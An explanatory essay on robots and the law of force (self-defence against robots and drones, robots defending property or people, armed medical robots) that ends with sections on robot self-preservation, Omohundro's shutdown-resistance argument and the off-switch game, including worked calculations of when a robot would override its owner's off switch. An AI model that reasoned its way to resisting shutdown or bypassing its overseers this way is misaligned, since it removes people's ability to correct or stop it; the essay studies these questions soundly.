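The robot was working properly and would have passed without touching her. Zhu and colleagues would still regard the kick as justified. She believed that harm was about to happen, and her belief was reasonable for someone alone at night with something accelerating towards her from behind. A kick that damages property is also a modest response to a feared assault.

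Small changes to the facts would alter the result. If the robot had already passed and she had run after it to kick it, the danger would have been over. If she had fired a gun at it, she would have endangered other people in the street. If it had been daylight and the robot had been in full view with a familiar company's name on its side, a jury might doubt that she was frightened. In the original case, the owner would have to pay for a new camera even though it had broken no rule, unless it could show that her fear was unreasonable.

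More polite behaviour alone might not have prevented the kick. In another hypothetical case from Zhu and colleagues, a robot stays near the centre of a man's field of view so that it is easy to see. He is trying to read the numbers on passing buses, and the robot frightens him because it seems fixated on him.

Zhu and colleagues make four recommendations:

- **Tell the public who comes first.** Companies and research organisations should announce that in a direct physical conflict a person's wellbeing always counts for more than the robot's, even if the robot is destroyed.
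- **Look for shared signals.** Researchers should find out whether people react consistently to any robot behaviours, and whether these could form a standard set of norms.
- **Study differences between groups.** Researchers should record how attitudes vary, especially among people whom earlier technologies have harmed. Police forces have often sent robots to patrol low-income Black neighbourhoods, and women have repeatedly been the targets of unwanted surveillance by drones.
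- **Write standards for bystanders.** Bodies such as the IEEE, an international engineering association, should specify how robots interact with people who neither use nor understand them. The IEEE's transparency standard covers such people only in relation to data privacy.

The second and third recommendations may conflict. If groups differ widely in what they find threatening, there may be no signal that reassures everyone. Zhu and colleagues accept that norms may be hard to establish. Differences between groups also matter in court, since a woman who has been followed by a drone before has a stronger claim that her fear was reasonable.

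### Robots that trespass or spy

A robot can also be unwelcome without seeming about to hurt anyone. Froomkin and Colangelo concentrate on these cases in *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones* (2015) because they consider them more interesting than open physical attack. They ask, for instance, whether a landowner may shoot down a trespassing drone. They mainly examine how far tort law, under which people sue each other for damage, permits self-help, meaning action taken without waiting for a court or the police.

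The Volokh Conspiracy's *Self-defense against overflying drones*, in which two writers summarise their own 2014 draft, argues that people have the most freedom to use force against a robot when they fear for their safety, because life counts for more than property. When a robot threatens only property, the test is close to a comparison of costs, and the defender may not destroy more value than she protects. If a drone worth $1,000 is about to land on $50 worth of seedlings, she must let it land or find a gentler way to stop it. On this argument, a landowner may never shoot down a drone merely for flying over her land, because shooting endangers others in a city and the trespass does so little harm in the country.

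Froomkin and Colangelo want the right to protect privacy to be "quite broad", because someone a drone photographs through a window cannot know what the operator will do with the pictures, the harm is hard to estimate in advance, and the drone will be gone before any court can act. They expect that, at least while drones are new, violent self-help will seem reasonable even when the threat to privacy is small or imaginary, as long as there is little risk to bystanders.

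Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, takes a narrower view. Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?* quotes him as saying that tort law generally "frowns on self-help" and that a person would probably need to face a physical threat, or perhaps a threat to property, to justify shooting down a drone. In Government Technology's *Robotics Law Expert Weighs in on Drone Regulations and Drunk Droning*, he says that someone who hits a hovering drone with a baseball bat may end up suing the operator for trespass while the operator sues her for damaging the drone. If the drone had flown at her face, self-defence would excuse her.

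Cases suggest that shooting at a drone is legally risky. The draft's summary mentions a man in New Jersey who fired a shotgun at a drone and was charged with criminal mischief and possessing a weapon for an unlawful purpose. In *Joe v. McBay*, a California small-claims case, the parties disagreed about whose land a drone was above when McBay's son shot it down. The judge held that McBay had acted unreasonably regardless of where the drone was. Froomkin objected that the location should matter, but the judge's approach was closer to Calo's. Neither case settles how a court would treat someone who shot down a drone that was filming through a bedroom window.

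### When a prosecutor brings the case

*The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), a chapter in a book edited by Sabine Gless and Helena Whalen-Bridge, discusses whether someone who deliberately destroys a dangerous robot has a defence in criminal law. She may be able to plead necessity, the defence that she chose the lesser evil. This works if the robot was about to cause serious injury, but it may fail if she shot down a very expensive drone to stop it taking pictures, because the loss may outweigh the harm she prevented.

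Self-defence could then help her more, especially in Germany, where it doesn't require proportionality. A defendant there may destroy something valuable to stop an unlawful attack on a fairly minor interest. But the chapter discusses whether an "unlawful attack" needs a human attacker. The same question arises in the United States, where the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state criminal laws, refers to unlawful force "by another person".

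When a person steers a drone remotely, the operator is plausibly the attacker and the drone his tool, like a gun. An autonomous robot that strays into a garden because of a software error is harder to classify, since nobody directed it there. If the law requires a human attacker, a German defendant might have more freedom to destroy a drone steered by a voyeur than one that had malfunctioned, even though she could not tell them apart from the ground. The robot's status as property would then have opposite effects in different branches of law. Froomkin and Colangelo treat it as a reason to allow more force, but here it could remove the broader defence.

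### Do broad rights encourage vandalism?

If the law lets people destroy robots they merely believe are dangerous or spying, vandals could claim they were afraid, and nervous people could become quicker to strike. Froomkin and Colangelo acknowledge part of this problem. They expect that some people will be too willing to destroy robots and that tort law will tolerate it, because an ordinary person cannot judge an unfamiliar machine's capabilities in a few seconds.

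The objection is weak as a prediction about vandals. The children in the shopping centre were not relying on a legal privilege, and one would not protect a crowd that burns an empty taxi. A person who kicks a robot for fun has no reasonable fear to plead. Many robots carry cameras, so a recording may show whether the defendant backed away in alarm or laughed with friends. None of the studies described here tested whether people attack robots more often when they know the law allows self-defence, so the size of any effect is unknown.

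The objection is stronger when applied to people who are sincere but too quick to act. A broad right to protect privacy gives them the most freedom to act in the cases they know least about, since a person on the ground can't see whether a camera is recording. Zhu and colleagues' first recommendation could make this worse if companies advertised it carelessly. The message "Your safety comes before our robot" is accurate, but some people would remember it as permission to hit robots that annoy them. An announcement that also explained how to stop the robot would give a frightened person an alternative to kicking it.

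In GE's interview *Robot Law*, Froomkin points out that under the test based on value, the more expensive a drone looks, the less right anyone has to damage it. Manufacturers would then have a reason to make cheap robots look expensive, which would protect the robots without making anyone safer.

Froomkin and Colangelo's main remedy is to reduce uncertainty while keeping the right to self-help. They propose banning armed robots in the United States and requiring mobile robots to carry lights, registration numbers and markings showing whether they have cameras or microphones. Drones would also carry a radio chip that identifies them. If an owner had declared a robot harmless in a standard, recognisable way, the law could presume that force against it was unreasonable. A false declaration would count as fraud or worse.

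Labelling robots answers much of the objection, because a person who attacked a clearly marked, harmless robot would have a poor excuse. But even a small number of armed or spying robots with false labels would make it reasonable to distrust the rest, and labels would then no longer protect honest owners. People also need time and light to read a label, and the woman on the dark pavement had less than four seconds.

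## May a robot use force against a person?

Robots currently have no legal rights, including a right of self-defence. If a robot pushes someone, a court would ask whether the people who own, program or operate it were entitled to use that force through a machine. The answer depends mainly on what the force protects. They could justify very little force to protect the robot itself, but much more to protect a person.

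### The robot as property

The law treats a robot as property. Lintvedt and Sandvik point out in *Robots*, a chapter on robots and crime, that a person may even break her own. A company that catches a vandal kicking its delivery robot therefore has the ordinary right to defend property. In most American states, an owner who is present may use reasonable force against someone damaging her belongings, usually after telling him to stop. She may pull his hand off the robot or push him away. She may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure him unless he also threatens a person.

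*Katko v. Briney* concerned a couple, Edward and Bertha Briney, who left the defence of their empty farmhouse to a machine. After many break-ins, they boarded up the windows and put up "no trespass" signs. In 1967 they also fixed a shotgun to a bed, wired its trigger to the bedroom door and aimed it at the height of a person's legs. No sign mentioned the gun. Marvin Katko broke in to take old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost part of his lower leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages even though he had been stealing, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the award in 1971.

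The court in Katko v. Briney reasoned that human safety matters more than property, and that an owner may not do through a device what he could not lawfully do in person. If Edward Briney had been standing in the bedroom, he could not lawfully have shot Katko for stealing jars, so he could not set a gun to do it. The same reasoning applies to a robot that guards itself or an empty warehouse. A company doesn't gain a right to injure vandals by using software to do it, however autonomous the software is.

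The law may allow less force from a device than from an owner who is present. Texas lets owners use deadly force against some thefts and vandalism at night, but does not extend this permission to devices. The Model Penal Code sets three conditions for a device that protects property. The owner must not have designed it to kill or seriously injure, or know that it creates a substantial risk of doing so. Using it must be reasonable in the circumstances. Finally, it must be a kind of device people customarily use for the purpose, like barbed wire, or the owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders.

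A delivery robot with a siren would easily meet these conditions. A robot that gave vandals electric shocks would not be customary, so its owner would at least have to warn people, and the shock might be unlawful even with a warning if it could make someone fall into traffic. Cooney and colleagues mention a security robot that shot water at loiterers outside an American bar in 2008. Water is unlikely to injure anyone, but people standing on a public pavement aren't trespassing, so the bar would have had no property right to enforce.

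Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, argues that courts should not treat future private security robots like spring guns, the legal name for traps such as the Brineys'. According to Cooney and colleagues' summary, she expects such robots to cause some deaths and injuries, but also to have some ability to distinguish a deadly threat from petty crime or an innocent mistake. In *People v. Ceballos* (1974), the Supreme Court of California condemned a trap gun that had shot a teenager breaking into a garage, partly because a trap lacks this ability, whereas an owner who is present may realise that deadly force is unnecessary.

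A robot that reliably made this distinction would overcome the Californian court's objection. It would not have helped the Brineys, whose gun shot an actual thief, because they lost for using too much force to protect some jars. Joh's argument therefore matters most for robots that guard people as well as goods, since some of the threats they detect could justify serious force.

### Would moral status change the answer?

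All this assumes that damage to a robot harms only its owner. Some philosophers and lawyers ask what would follow if a robot had moral status, meaning that it mattered for its own sake, perhaps because it could suffer.

If a robot could feel pain or lose something like a life, proportionality would have to consider more than the cost of repairs. It would then seem arbitrary to let a person fight off an attacker but require the robot to submit because its body is made of metal. Lintvedt and Sandvik note that police officers may use force to save their own lives, but that the same reaction from a robot might be excessive because the robot is not alive. That argument would fail if the robot had a comparable interest in surviving. Cooney and colleagues mention a campaign by a group called Autonomous Advocacy, which includes self-defence among the rights it wants for robots.

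By contrast, the chapter on criminal law in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's book says it is premature to treat humans and robots as equivalent. It predicts that people will not extend their own rights to robots while the two differ in body, social competence and emotional expression, even if robots become highly intelligent. But this is a prediction about what people will accept, and if a robot could suffer, its suffering would matter even if people were unwilling to recognise it.

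A stronger objection is that moral status does not automatically include a right to injure people. Cruelty laws protect a dog for its own sake, but they do not entitle it to bite a man who kicks it. A robot may also lose less than a person would if its body were destroyed. If engineers could restore its memory and character from a copy, the destruction would be closer to an injury than to a killing, and deadly force to prevent it would be excessive.

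Legal personhood would not give a robot any right to use force. A company is a legal person that can own property and sue, but nobody may kill a burglar to save it from bankruptcy. The chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's book discusses a similar status for robots, which would make them easier to sue. Their makers or owners would have to provide them with funds to compensate accident victims.

In practice, scientists also have no accepted test for whether a machine can suffer. A manufacturer could program a robot to scream and plead when someone kicks it. If the law allowed force on the basis of such behaviour, a company could use this programming to gain a right it lacks under *Katko*, the right to injure vandals. Lintvedt and Sandvik describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kamil Mamak that avoids this problem by making public violence against robots a crime against public morality. The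 state could then punish the vandal without anyone having to decide whether the robot had been hurt, and without letting the robot hit back.

Cooney and colleagues cite an experiment by Bartneck and Keijsers in which participants found it more acceptable for an abused human to fight back than for an abused robot.

### The case for defending people

When a robot protects a person, someone could be hurt or killed on either side, so the main objection in *Katko* no longer applies. Cooney and colleagues introduce the subject with the murder of Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed near her home in New York in 1964. Over about half an hour, neighbours failed to hear, ignored or misunderstood her cries. An attacker chooses the time and usually picks someone weaker, while the victim loses seconds working out what is happening. A passer-by who helps may be injured, or prosecuted for using too much force.

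A cleaning robot that encounters an attack in a lobby at three in the morning would not be tired or afraid, and its owner could replace it. A frightened person may strike early and hard because she could be badly hurt if she misjudges the danger. The robot can put itself in the way and take the first blow, so it may be able to stop the attack with less force than she would need, which could benefit the attacker too.

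Cooney and colleagues compare a robot's choice of whether to use force against an attacker with the trolley problem, in which a vehicle will hit five people unless it turns and hits one. In their version, the five are somewhere they should not be and the one is not, so the vehicle spares the innocent person by continuing, whereas a robot that does nothing during an attack abandons the innocent person. The outcome of the robot's choice is also less certain, because it may be too weak to stop the attacker or may hurt him more than he would have hurt the victim. Fights are also far more common than situations like the trolley problem. Cooney and colleagues cite a survey in which a third of high-school students said they had recently been in a fight.

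Cooney and colleagues report an argument by Terzian that robotic weapons count as "arms" under the Second Amendment to the US Constitution, which would give people a right to be defended by robots. Even if courts accepted this, a right to own a weapon would not determine when its owner may use it. The Brineys were held liable for injuring a trespasser with a spring gun.

### Misread scenes, excessive force and unclear responsibility

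A robot would have to distinguish attacks from play-fights, rehearsals and rough embraces. Because real attacks are rare, even a very accurate system could make mostly wrong interventions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a robot observes 10,000 scenes in which one person grabs, pushes or chases another, and that only one is a real attack. Its software detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless scenes:

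- Expected interventions against real attackers: 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1
- Expected interventions against innocent people: 9,999 × 0.001 ≈ 10

About ten out of eleven interventions would therefore be mistakes. For nine out of ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. A robot needs much stronger evidence before it uses force than before it sounds a siren, because a mistaken shove could break someone's hip, while a mistaken siren does little harm.

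Even a robot that correctly detects an attack may target the wrong person, such as a victim who has just taken the knife from her attacker. Asaro's *Hands up, Don't Shoot!* (2016) considers robots that use violent or lethal force, chiefly for police work. According to Cooney and colleagues, Asaro advises against developing them and points out that ordinary objects such as sticks and rocks can be weapons, and that people who are deaf, blind or mentally ill need special consideration. A deaf man, for instance, will not hear a spoken order to let go.

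Even a robot that identifies the attacker correctly may injure him more than necessary. Robots have hard surfaces, sharp edges, and batteries that can explode. A robot may also fall on the person it is protecting.

People might also rely on such robots too much. Cooney and colleagues cite a simulated emergency in which participants followed the advice of a robot they had already seen malfunction. A victim who expects help from a robot may wait for it instead of running. Cooney and colleagues also note that violent crime rose in the United States after states expanded the right to self-defence with "stand your ground" laws. They doubt that unarmed robots would have the same effect as these laws, which encourage defence by people who often carry guns, but they recommend caution.

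One reply to these objections is that a robot need not be perfect. Cooney and colleagues cite Lin and others, who suggest aiming first for robots that perform better than people in some respects, especially in avoiding unlawful acts. This standard is sensible for a robot that replaces a guard, but less helpful for one posted where there was no guard before, because every mistaken shove then adds an injury that must be weighed against the attacks the robot stops.

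Responsibility is also harder to assign than when a person intervenes. The law makes allowances for people who act out of fear or to save those they love. In discussing self-driving cars that cannot avoid hitting someone, the chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's book argues that a programmer has no such excuse, because she is not in acute distress when she decides. The same seems true of a programmer who sets the level of certainty at which a robot will strike. In the same book, Thomas Weigend considers making companies criminally responsible for harm their robots cause, but only if people acting for the company were at least negligent. Under that rule, some victims of honest, careful mistakes would have a claim for compensation, but there would be nobody to prosecute.

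A robot's failure to act could also expose its maker to lawsuits. Cooney and colleagues imagine an attack victim who sues the maker of a robot vacuum cleaner because it kept cleaning during the attack and drowned out her calls for help. That claim looks weak today, since people don't buy vacuum cleaners for protection. But if companies advertised defence as a feature, they could be sued when a robot failed to intervene as well as when it intervened wrongly.

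### Arming robots that carry the wounded

Retter (2024) makes the most detailed argument for arming a protective robot in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms*, an essay published by the University of Edinburgh's law school. One robot that might evacuate soldiers is the Battlefield Extraction Assist Robot, which can pick up a wounded soldier and carry him away. An operator controls it at present, but its developers plan to make it more autonomous, and Retter assumes that future robots would decide for themselves whether to shoot.

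The First Geneva Convention of 1949 forbids attacks on wounded soldiers and on the medics who treat them. Because some armies attack them anyway, medics may carry small personal weapons to defend themselves and their patients without losing their protected status. The case for letting a robot defend a patient is that the patient has a right to life and may be too badly hurt to protect himself, and that the Convention obliges others to protect him.

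Retter argues that even an empty robot may use force to survive. Medics may carry weapons partly because nobody can ask them to sacrifice their lives, and Retter accepts that this reason does not apply to a machine. But the Convention also protects medics without patients and empty ambulances, because they will be needed later. Retter extends this reasoning to robots, since a destroyed robot cannot rescue the next casualty.

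This last step is questionable. Forbidding an enemy to shoot at an empty ambulance is different from allowing the ambulance to kill him if he does. No patient is in immediate danger when he fires, and the same reasoning would seem to allow a driverless truck carrying bandages to shoot back. The argument is stronger when wounded soldiers are nearby and only the robot can evacuate them.

Retter answers several objections to arming the robots:

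- **Misreading.** An approaching soldier may want to surrender, speak to the robot or inspect it. The enemy may lawfully capture a medical robot or check what it is doing, and a robot that fired at him would commit a hostile act and lose its protection. Retter would therefore require a high degree of certainty before it used force. Since a robot can survive more gunfire than a person, it could wait until somebody shot at it, and try warnings and non-lethal means first.
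- **Firing on its own side.** Medics must care for wounded enemies as well as their own soldiers, so the robot would have to defend an enemy patient against the army that sent it. Retter thinks this may discourage armies from buying such robots, but points out that human medics already have the same duty.
- **Responsibility.** A commander could answer for sending the robot where harm was foreseeable, and a developer for leaving a legal rule out of its program. If nobody will accept responsibility in advance, Retter would not deploy the robot.

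The first answer works better for an empty robot than for one carrying a patient, because a bullet that the robot survives may kill the patient. Retter suggests that the robot could place itself between the patient and the gunfire, but this would be difficult if shots came from several directions. Arming the robot could also attract the attacks that the gun is meant to deter, because an enemy soldier a few hundred metres away may be unable to tell an armed medical robot from an armed combat robot.

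Retter does not claim the technology is ready. The essay recommends relying on human medics or unarmed robots until it is, because introducing armed robots too early could make things worse. Defending other uncrewed military vehicles raises different questions, since the enemy may lawfully attack most of them.

### What people accept in staged videos

Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues (*Robot Self-defense*, 2022) and Cooney and colleagues (2023) asked whether the public would accept a robot that used force to defend someone. The first experiment took place in Japan. The second used the same eight animated videos and added American participants, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

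For the comparison, the researchers recruited 304 people in Japan through an agency and 307 in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They excluded people who gave incomplete answers or the same rating to everything, which left 299 Japanese and 249 American participants.

Each video lasted eight seconds. An attacker on the left assaulted a victim on the right, and a defender entered to stop the assault. After each video, participants rated the statement "I can accept the actions of the defender" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table lists the videos and the country whose participants rated each one significantly higher.

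| Video | Attacker | Defender | Defender's response | Higher acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unarmed human | Human | Pushes | United States |
| 2 | Unarmed human | Humanoid robot | Pushes | United States |
| 3 | Unarmed human | Self-driving vehicle | Pushes | United States |
| 4 | Humanoid robot | Human | Pushes | No clear difference |
| 5 | Humanoid robot | Humanoid robot | Pushes | No clear difference |
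| 6 | Human using lethal force | Humanoid robot | Uses lethal force | United States |
| 7 | Human using lethal force | Humanoid robot | Pushes | Japan |
| 8 | Human using lethal force | Humanoid robot | Disarms | Japan |

Most ratings were favourable. Only the Japanese rating of the self-driving vehicle averaged below the neutral midpoint. The vehicle was also the least accepted defender in the United States. Japanese participants preferred a human defender to a humanoid robot in otherwise identical videos, while Americans showed no significant preference.

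Cooney and colleagues measured these effects with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors have been set aside. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large. The choice of video had a large effect (0.170). Country alone had almost none (0.007), and the overall difference between countries was not statistically significant. The interaction between country and video had a medium effect (0.073), so the two groups differed mainly in which defences they preferred.

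The Japanese ratings partly followed the legal idea of proportionality. Participants found the same push by a robot more acceptable against an attacker using lethal force than against an unarmed one, and found disarming the lethal attacker more acceptable still. But they rated the robot's use of lethal force against a lethal attack lower than any other defence except the vehicle's, even though the law would often allow a person to use it. Americans also found the robot's lethal force less acceptable than its gentler responses to the same attack.

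Participants may have disliked shooting in general rather than robots with guns in particular, because no video showed a human defender using lethal force. The comparison of countries is also uncertain because the samples differed in other ways. About half of the Japanese participants were women, compared with fewer than a third of the Americans, and Cooney and colleagues note that men tend to view firearms and force more favourably. The researchers also discarded 19% of the American answers but fewer than 2% of the Japanese ones. Any careless American answers that remained could have obscured differences between the videos.

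The videos always made it clear who the attacker was, and the defender always arrived in time. The ratings therefore show which successful defences people find more acceptable when the facts are certain. They cannot show how people would react if a robot shoved the wrong man or broke the attacker's neck, whether a real victim would trust the robot, or whether bystanders would try to stop it. Cooney and colleagues say future work should study defences that fail.

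The 2023 experiment did not compare autonomous robots with remotely operated ones. Other research that Cooney and colleagues review suggests that people feel more secure with remote operation, even when they accept that machines may make fewer errors. People were also more willing to take advice from a robot that somebody appeared to control, but children and students thought a robot less intelligent once they learned that a person was operating it. None of these findings concerned a robot fighting an attacker, so a preference for a human operator there is plausible but untested. An operator might recognise a play-fight that software misses, but only if he is watching at the right moment.

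### One attack, two defenders

Cooney and colleagues end with a fictional attack outside an apartment building. The scenario can be adapted to compare a human defender with a robot. A woman comes home at one in the morning. A man catches her at the locked front door, grips her arm and raises a knife. The building's caretaker is three metres away.

Suppose first that the caretaker is a person. He shouts, but the man doesn't let go of the woman. The police are minutes away, and she cannot retreat because the man is holding her. Force is therefore necessary. The caretaker pushes the man hard, and the man falls and breaks his wrist. The push is proportionate, because a broken wrist is a much smaller harm than a stabbing. If a push could not have stopped the stabbing, the caretaker could probably have used deadly force. But once the man has dropped the knife and is lying still, kicking him would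 be unnecessary and so unlawful. If the knife turns out to be a prop in a student film, the caretaker may still have a defence if his mistake was reasonable.

Suppose that the caretaker is a humanoid robot. The threat to the woman is the same, but the robot has other options, so less force may be necessary. It can unlock the door by radio, sound an alarm and flood the entrance with light. It can also put its arm in the path of the knife, which nobody would expect of the human caretaker. If none of this would free her in time, a push is as necessary as it was for the human. The robot should not have to try every gentle option first while the man stabs her.

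The push is also proportionate if it is no harder than the caretaker's. But the robot's designers must consider the whole movement, including the chance that the robot will lose its balance and fall on the woman. Deadly force might satisfy the traditional test, since her life is in danger. Cooney and colleagues add the condition that intervening would probably cause less harm than doing nothing. This is stricter than the law for people, who may injure several attackers to save one victim. A strict count of injuries could therefore forbid a robot to rescue someone from a gang. A better rule would weigh harm to the victim more heavily than harm to the attackers, but still require the robot to use the least force that would work.

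If the knife is a prop, a court would have to judge how the developers prepared the robot. It could examine whether they had tested it on harmless scenes that look like attacks, and who had set the confidence threshold for pushing someone.

In Cooney and colleagues' version, the robot keeps hold of the struggling man while the woman runs inside and the police take control of the robot remotely. The grip protects her until the door closes behind her. After that, holding him no longer defends her and becomes detention, which self-defence law does not authorise. A human caretaker might be able to rely on the power of citizen's arrest, but the robot's owner would have to persuade a court that a citizen can make an arrest through a machine, or that the police had taken over in time.

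## Why would a robot protect itself or resist being switched off?

The caretaker robot in the previous example uses force for somebody else's sake. The law gives a robot little room to use force to protect itself, but a robot may still try to avoid damage, capture or shutdown. It might do so because engineers programmed it to, because it has a task it can finish only while running, or because the LLM that controls it learned the behaviour in training without anybody intending it.

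### A delivery robot that flees

Programmed self-protection is usually harmless. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall, cited in Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Nobody finds this alarming, because the behaviour is simple and designers programmed it.

Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder (2017), in *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats*, developed a more elaborate version for a delivery rover that thieves or vandals might attack. They modelled its defences on those of animals. The rover could flee, hide, or drop its parcel to distract a thief, much as a lizard sheds its tail. It could also play dead, protecting itself by shutting down for a while. None of these defences hurts the attacker.

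Chiu and colleagues used a drone as the attacker in their experiment and let the rover flee or hide. The rover's software adds up four equally weighted measurements: changes in the drone's distance, loudness and speed of approach, and how far the rover's own battery has run down. When the total passes a low threshold, the rover flees towards its destination at double speed. At a higher threshold it flees in unpredictable directions, and at the highest it heads for a hiding place. After a while it recalculates the risk and decides whether to resume its delivery.

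Chiu and colleagues ran the tests entirely in simulation. They generated 150 random sets of starting positions and ran each with three versions of the rover and two of the drone. The persistent drone never gave up, while the cautious drone turned back to save its battery. The table gives the number of runs out of 150.

| Outcome | All defences | Fleeing only | No self-protection |
|---|---|---|---|
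| Persistent drone: rover reached its destination | 116 | 138 | 138 |
| Persistent drone: rover caught | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Cautious drone: rover reached its destination | 143 | 145 | 145 |
| Cautious drone: rover caught | 6 | 2 | 5 |

Fleeing did not increase the number of deliveries, and the full set of defences reduced it. Hiding sometimes took the rover closer to the drone. In other runs the risk score rose and fell, so the rover kept switching between heading for its hiding place and heading for its destination until the drone caught up. Chiu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that robots benefit from self-protection, partly because fleeing usually left more distance between the rover and the drone, though a delivery company would care more about deliveries. The drone flew no faster than the rover normally drove, which may be why ignoring it worked so well.

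A human attacker would be harder to detect than this drone, because the simulator supplied the drone's position. On a real pavement, a robot that speeds up when something approaches could also frighten bystanders, as the accelerating robot frightened the woman walking home at night.

Engineers are still developing such systems. Usai and Rizzo (2025), in *A Neuro-Inspired Control Architecture to Enhance Robot Self-Preservation and Adaptation*, designed a controller for robots that move among obstacles of varying risk. According to their university, Politecnico di Torino, the controller imitates the brain's fast fear response, which triggers a defensive action from raw data before slower reasoning has finished. This "fear" is a control method that its designers can change or remove.

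### Staying on as a means to an end

Asimov's Third Law had to tell robots to protect themselves. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would do so without any such instruction. The argument has four steps:

1. The system chooses whichever action it expects to serve its goal best.
2. It can predict what will happen to itself, including that it will do nothing more for its goal once it is off or broken.
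3. For most goals, the expected result is therefore better if the system keeps running.
4. So it will tend to prevent its own shutdown if it can, unless something else in its design outweighs this.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the idea more simply: a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Such a robot could protect itself without fearing death or valuing its own existence. Self-protection is only an instrumental goal, which the robot would drop if shutting down produced more coffee.

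Omohundro calls self-protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument assumes that advanced systems behave roughly like the rational agents of economic theory, which assign a value to every outcome and choose the action with the highest expected value. Most robots do not work this way. The delivery rover compares a score with thresholds and has no model of its own future. An LLM that plans a robot's actions comes closer, since it can work out that a shutdown would interrupt its task, but this does not show that it consistently maximises anything.

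Thorstad (2026) also points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a system may have several goals, and some may count against resisting shutdown even if staying on helps with another. Suppose a robot values fetching the coffee at 10. It will resist a person who tells it to stop if it places no value on obeying her, but it will stop if disobeying her counts as a loss of 50, even though shutdown still prevents it from fetching the coffee. Omohundro's argument therefore gives a reason to expect self-protection, but its strength depends on what else the robot values and how much.

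### The off-switch game

A robot could also have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot that aims only to do what is good for a particular person but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which may mean disabling its off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

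Imagine a household robot that is about to throw away a pile of papers. It estimates a probability of 0.6 that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them away is worth +10 to the owner. With probability 0.4 she still needs them, and throwing them away is worth −10. The expected values are:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring to an owner who never makes a mistake: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

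Deferring is best because the owner stops the robot only when the papers matter. It beats acting at once by 4, the expected loss she prevents (0.4 × 10). If she reaches for the switch, the robot has no reason to stop her, because her decision is evidence that it was about to do harm.

Now suppose that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the papers are rubbish or not. She sometimes stops a useful action and sometimes allows a harmful one. Deferring is then worth:

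0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

If her error rate *e* is 0.1, deferring is worth 5. At *e* = 0.4 it is worth 2, the same as acting at once. At *e* = 0.5 it is worth 1, so a robot that maximises expected value will bypass her.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. If the payoffs stay at +10 and −10 and the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, where *p* is more than one half, then acting at once is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring is therefore better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, which means the owner is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will defer only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time.

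Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives, whatever the exact probabilities. They also examine people who make mistakes more often when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. As an example of when a robot should not defer, they describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows roughly what it should do and the child does not.

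This proof about incentives in a simple model refutes the claim that any goal-directed robot must have a reason to resist shutdown. It doesn't show that engineers can build a robot with the required aim, or that existing robots have that aim.

### What the game leaves out

Researchers call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps people's attempts to correct it or switch it off, and does not manipulate people to prevent those attempts. Much corrigibility research is about whether the off-switch game's result still holds in less idealised conditions.

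The original mathematical assumptions about beliefs and human error are typically unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the calculation to any pattern of both. A real robot would still need a good estimate of how reliable the person is. If it underestimates her reliability, it may override a correct decision to stop it.

The original game also assumes that the person knows at least as much about the situation as the robot does. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the two have different information, and even a robot helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes avoid shutdown. For example, a robot might be holding up a broken shelf above a child when its owner, in another room, reaches for the remote control. Her decision is sensible given what she knows, but the child is safer if the robot stays on. However, a robot with a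 faulty camera might resist for the same reason when there is no child.

A robot may also have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable its off switch, gather the information and decide for itself. In the household example, suppose the owner is wrong 10% of the time and a careful search of her calendar is wrong 5% of the time. Deferring to her is worth 5 and relying on the calendar is worth 5.5, so the robot does better by using the calendar. Critics call the limiting case the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned everything it can about people's preferences, it learns nothing new from their attempts to switch it off, so it no longer has a reason to defer.

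Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical objection in 2018. The robot defers because it is programmed to treat human commands as evidence about what is valuable. A programmer's mistake in that part of the system could remove its incentive to defer, though an off switch is meant to protect against such mistakes. Carey therefore favoured systems that would obey a shutdown command even if most of their other programming were wrong.

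Making every robot extremely uncertain would not solve these problems, because a robot that has no idea what its owner wants will keep asking her or do nothing useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from.

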